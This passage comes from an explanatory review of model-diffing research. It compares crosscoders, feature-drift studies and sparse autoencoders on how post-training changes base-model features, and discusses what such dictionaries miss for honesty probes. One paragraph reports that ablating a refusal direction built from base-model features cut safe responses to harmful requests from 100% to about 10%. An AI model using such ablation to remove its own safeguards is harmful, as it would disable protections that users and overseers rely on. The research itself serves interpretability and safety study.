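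Avoiding the template may lead a crosscoder to find fewer assistant-only features. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official Gemma template often broke the base model. They classified 265 of their crosscoder's 16,384 features (1.6%) as assistant-only, compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the usual penalty. Their smaller dictionary could also have contributed to the difference.

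### New features or old features in new places?

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training mainly changes when existing features are active. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the assistant versions of those models. The share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5% when the base models' input changed from ordinary text to chat data, and by only another 2% to 3% when the assistants replaced the base models.

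They then looked at the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about one in seven. Each dictionary allowed 100 active features per token, and roughly 18 to 67 of these were the same in both models. This is an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5, measured as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. Some loss of overlap was inevitable because the tokens were chosen for their differing activations. A comparison with a neutral fine-tuning run would show how much of the loss is unusual.

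Their test on refusal is stronger because it measures behaviour. From the base dictionary of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they selected the 64 features whose activity in the assistant rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the assistant's refusal direction. The cosine between the combined and original directions was only 0.51, but removing the combined direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the original did. Removing a direction built from 64 features selected by their activity in the base model cut the share only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features. Much of the assistant's refusal behaviour therefore seems to come from directions the base model already had. However, the two models received different prompt formats, which could account for some of the difference between the sets.

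This conclusion may only appear to contradict Minder and colleagues' finding of new features, because the two methods can represent the same change in opposite ways. Suppose a base model has a feature for danger that is active on crime reports, and post-training makes it active on harmful requests as well. A dictionary fitted to the base model cannot add features, so it can only show the old feature in a new place. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activity value for both models, so it needs an assistant-only feature to represent danger on the harmful requests. Minder and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new situations. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a third method, which starts with the base model's dictionary and continues training it on the fine-tuned model, so researchers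 can follow how each feature changes.

Other drift studies report large changes in features when simpler measures show little change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, further trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assistant on four separate tasks. After 2,000 examples of one reasoning task, the cosine between the original and new activations in a late layer was 0.960, but the cosine between their feature activities was 0.557. Chopra concludes that the similarity of the raw activations hides extensive changes.

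The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in its input can switch it off. Jeong found that even unrelated sentences have nearly parallel activations in the base model, which makes the raw cosine hard to interpret too. Fine-tuning on even 50 examples of one task changed the late-layer feature activities on all four tasks, which suggests that much of the drift is a general effect of fine-tuning.

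Results for reinforcement learning are similar. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the overlap between the features active before and after training fell from 1 to 0.716, which it describes as 28% turnover. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 83% of their features. Changes were largest in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Base dictionaries likewise transferred to the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

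### What a dictionary can miss

Researchers would not have found the knowledge-boundary feature with a truth probe, because nobody would have labelled examples for it. But a dictionary can miss changes that a simple probe would detect.

Feature dictionaries are trained to reconstruct activations, so they favour high-variance directions, as CKA does. In the earlier model where style had a variance of 100 and truth a variance of 1, leaving truth out of the dictionary would add only 1 to the average squared error. The dictionary in the reinforcement learning study left more than half of the variance unexplained throughout training, so a truth direction could easily be missing from it.

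Crosscoders also favour shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over an assistant-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. However, training may fill the reserved places even when the models share every concept, which could bring back false novelty. When Minder and colleagues let each model choose its active features separately, they got more assistant-only features but also more decoupling.

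Another solution is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested each method by adding its reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and measuring how much this closed the gap between the two models' predictions. The crosscoder closed 60% of the gap, and so did the part of the activations it had failed to reconstruct. The sparse autoencoder closed 88%.

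The length ratio also doesn't measure direction. If post-training rotated the output vector of a truth feature by 60° without changing its length, r would stay at 0.5 and the feature would count as shared, although a frozen probe might fail. The cosine between the feature's two output vectors would show the rotation. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, this cosine was above 0.9 for only 61% of shared features. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features in Claude with a very low or negative correlation between the two vectors, and suspected that the assistant was using old concepts in new ways. In studies of honesty, these features may deserve as much attention as the new ones.
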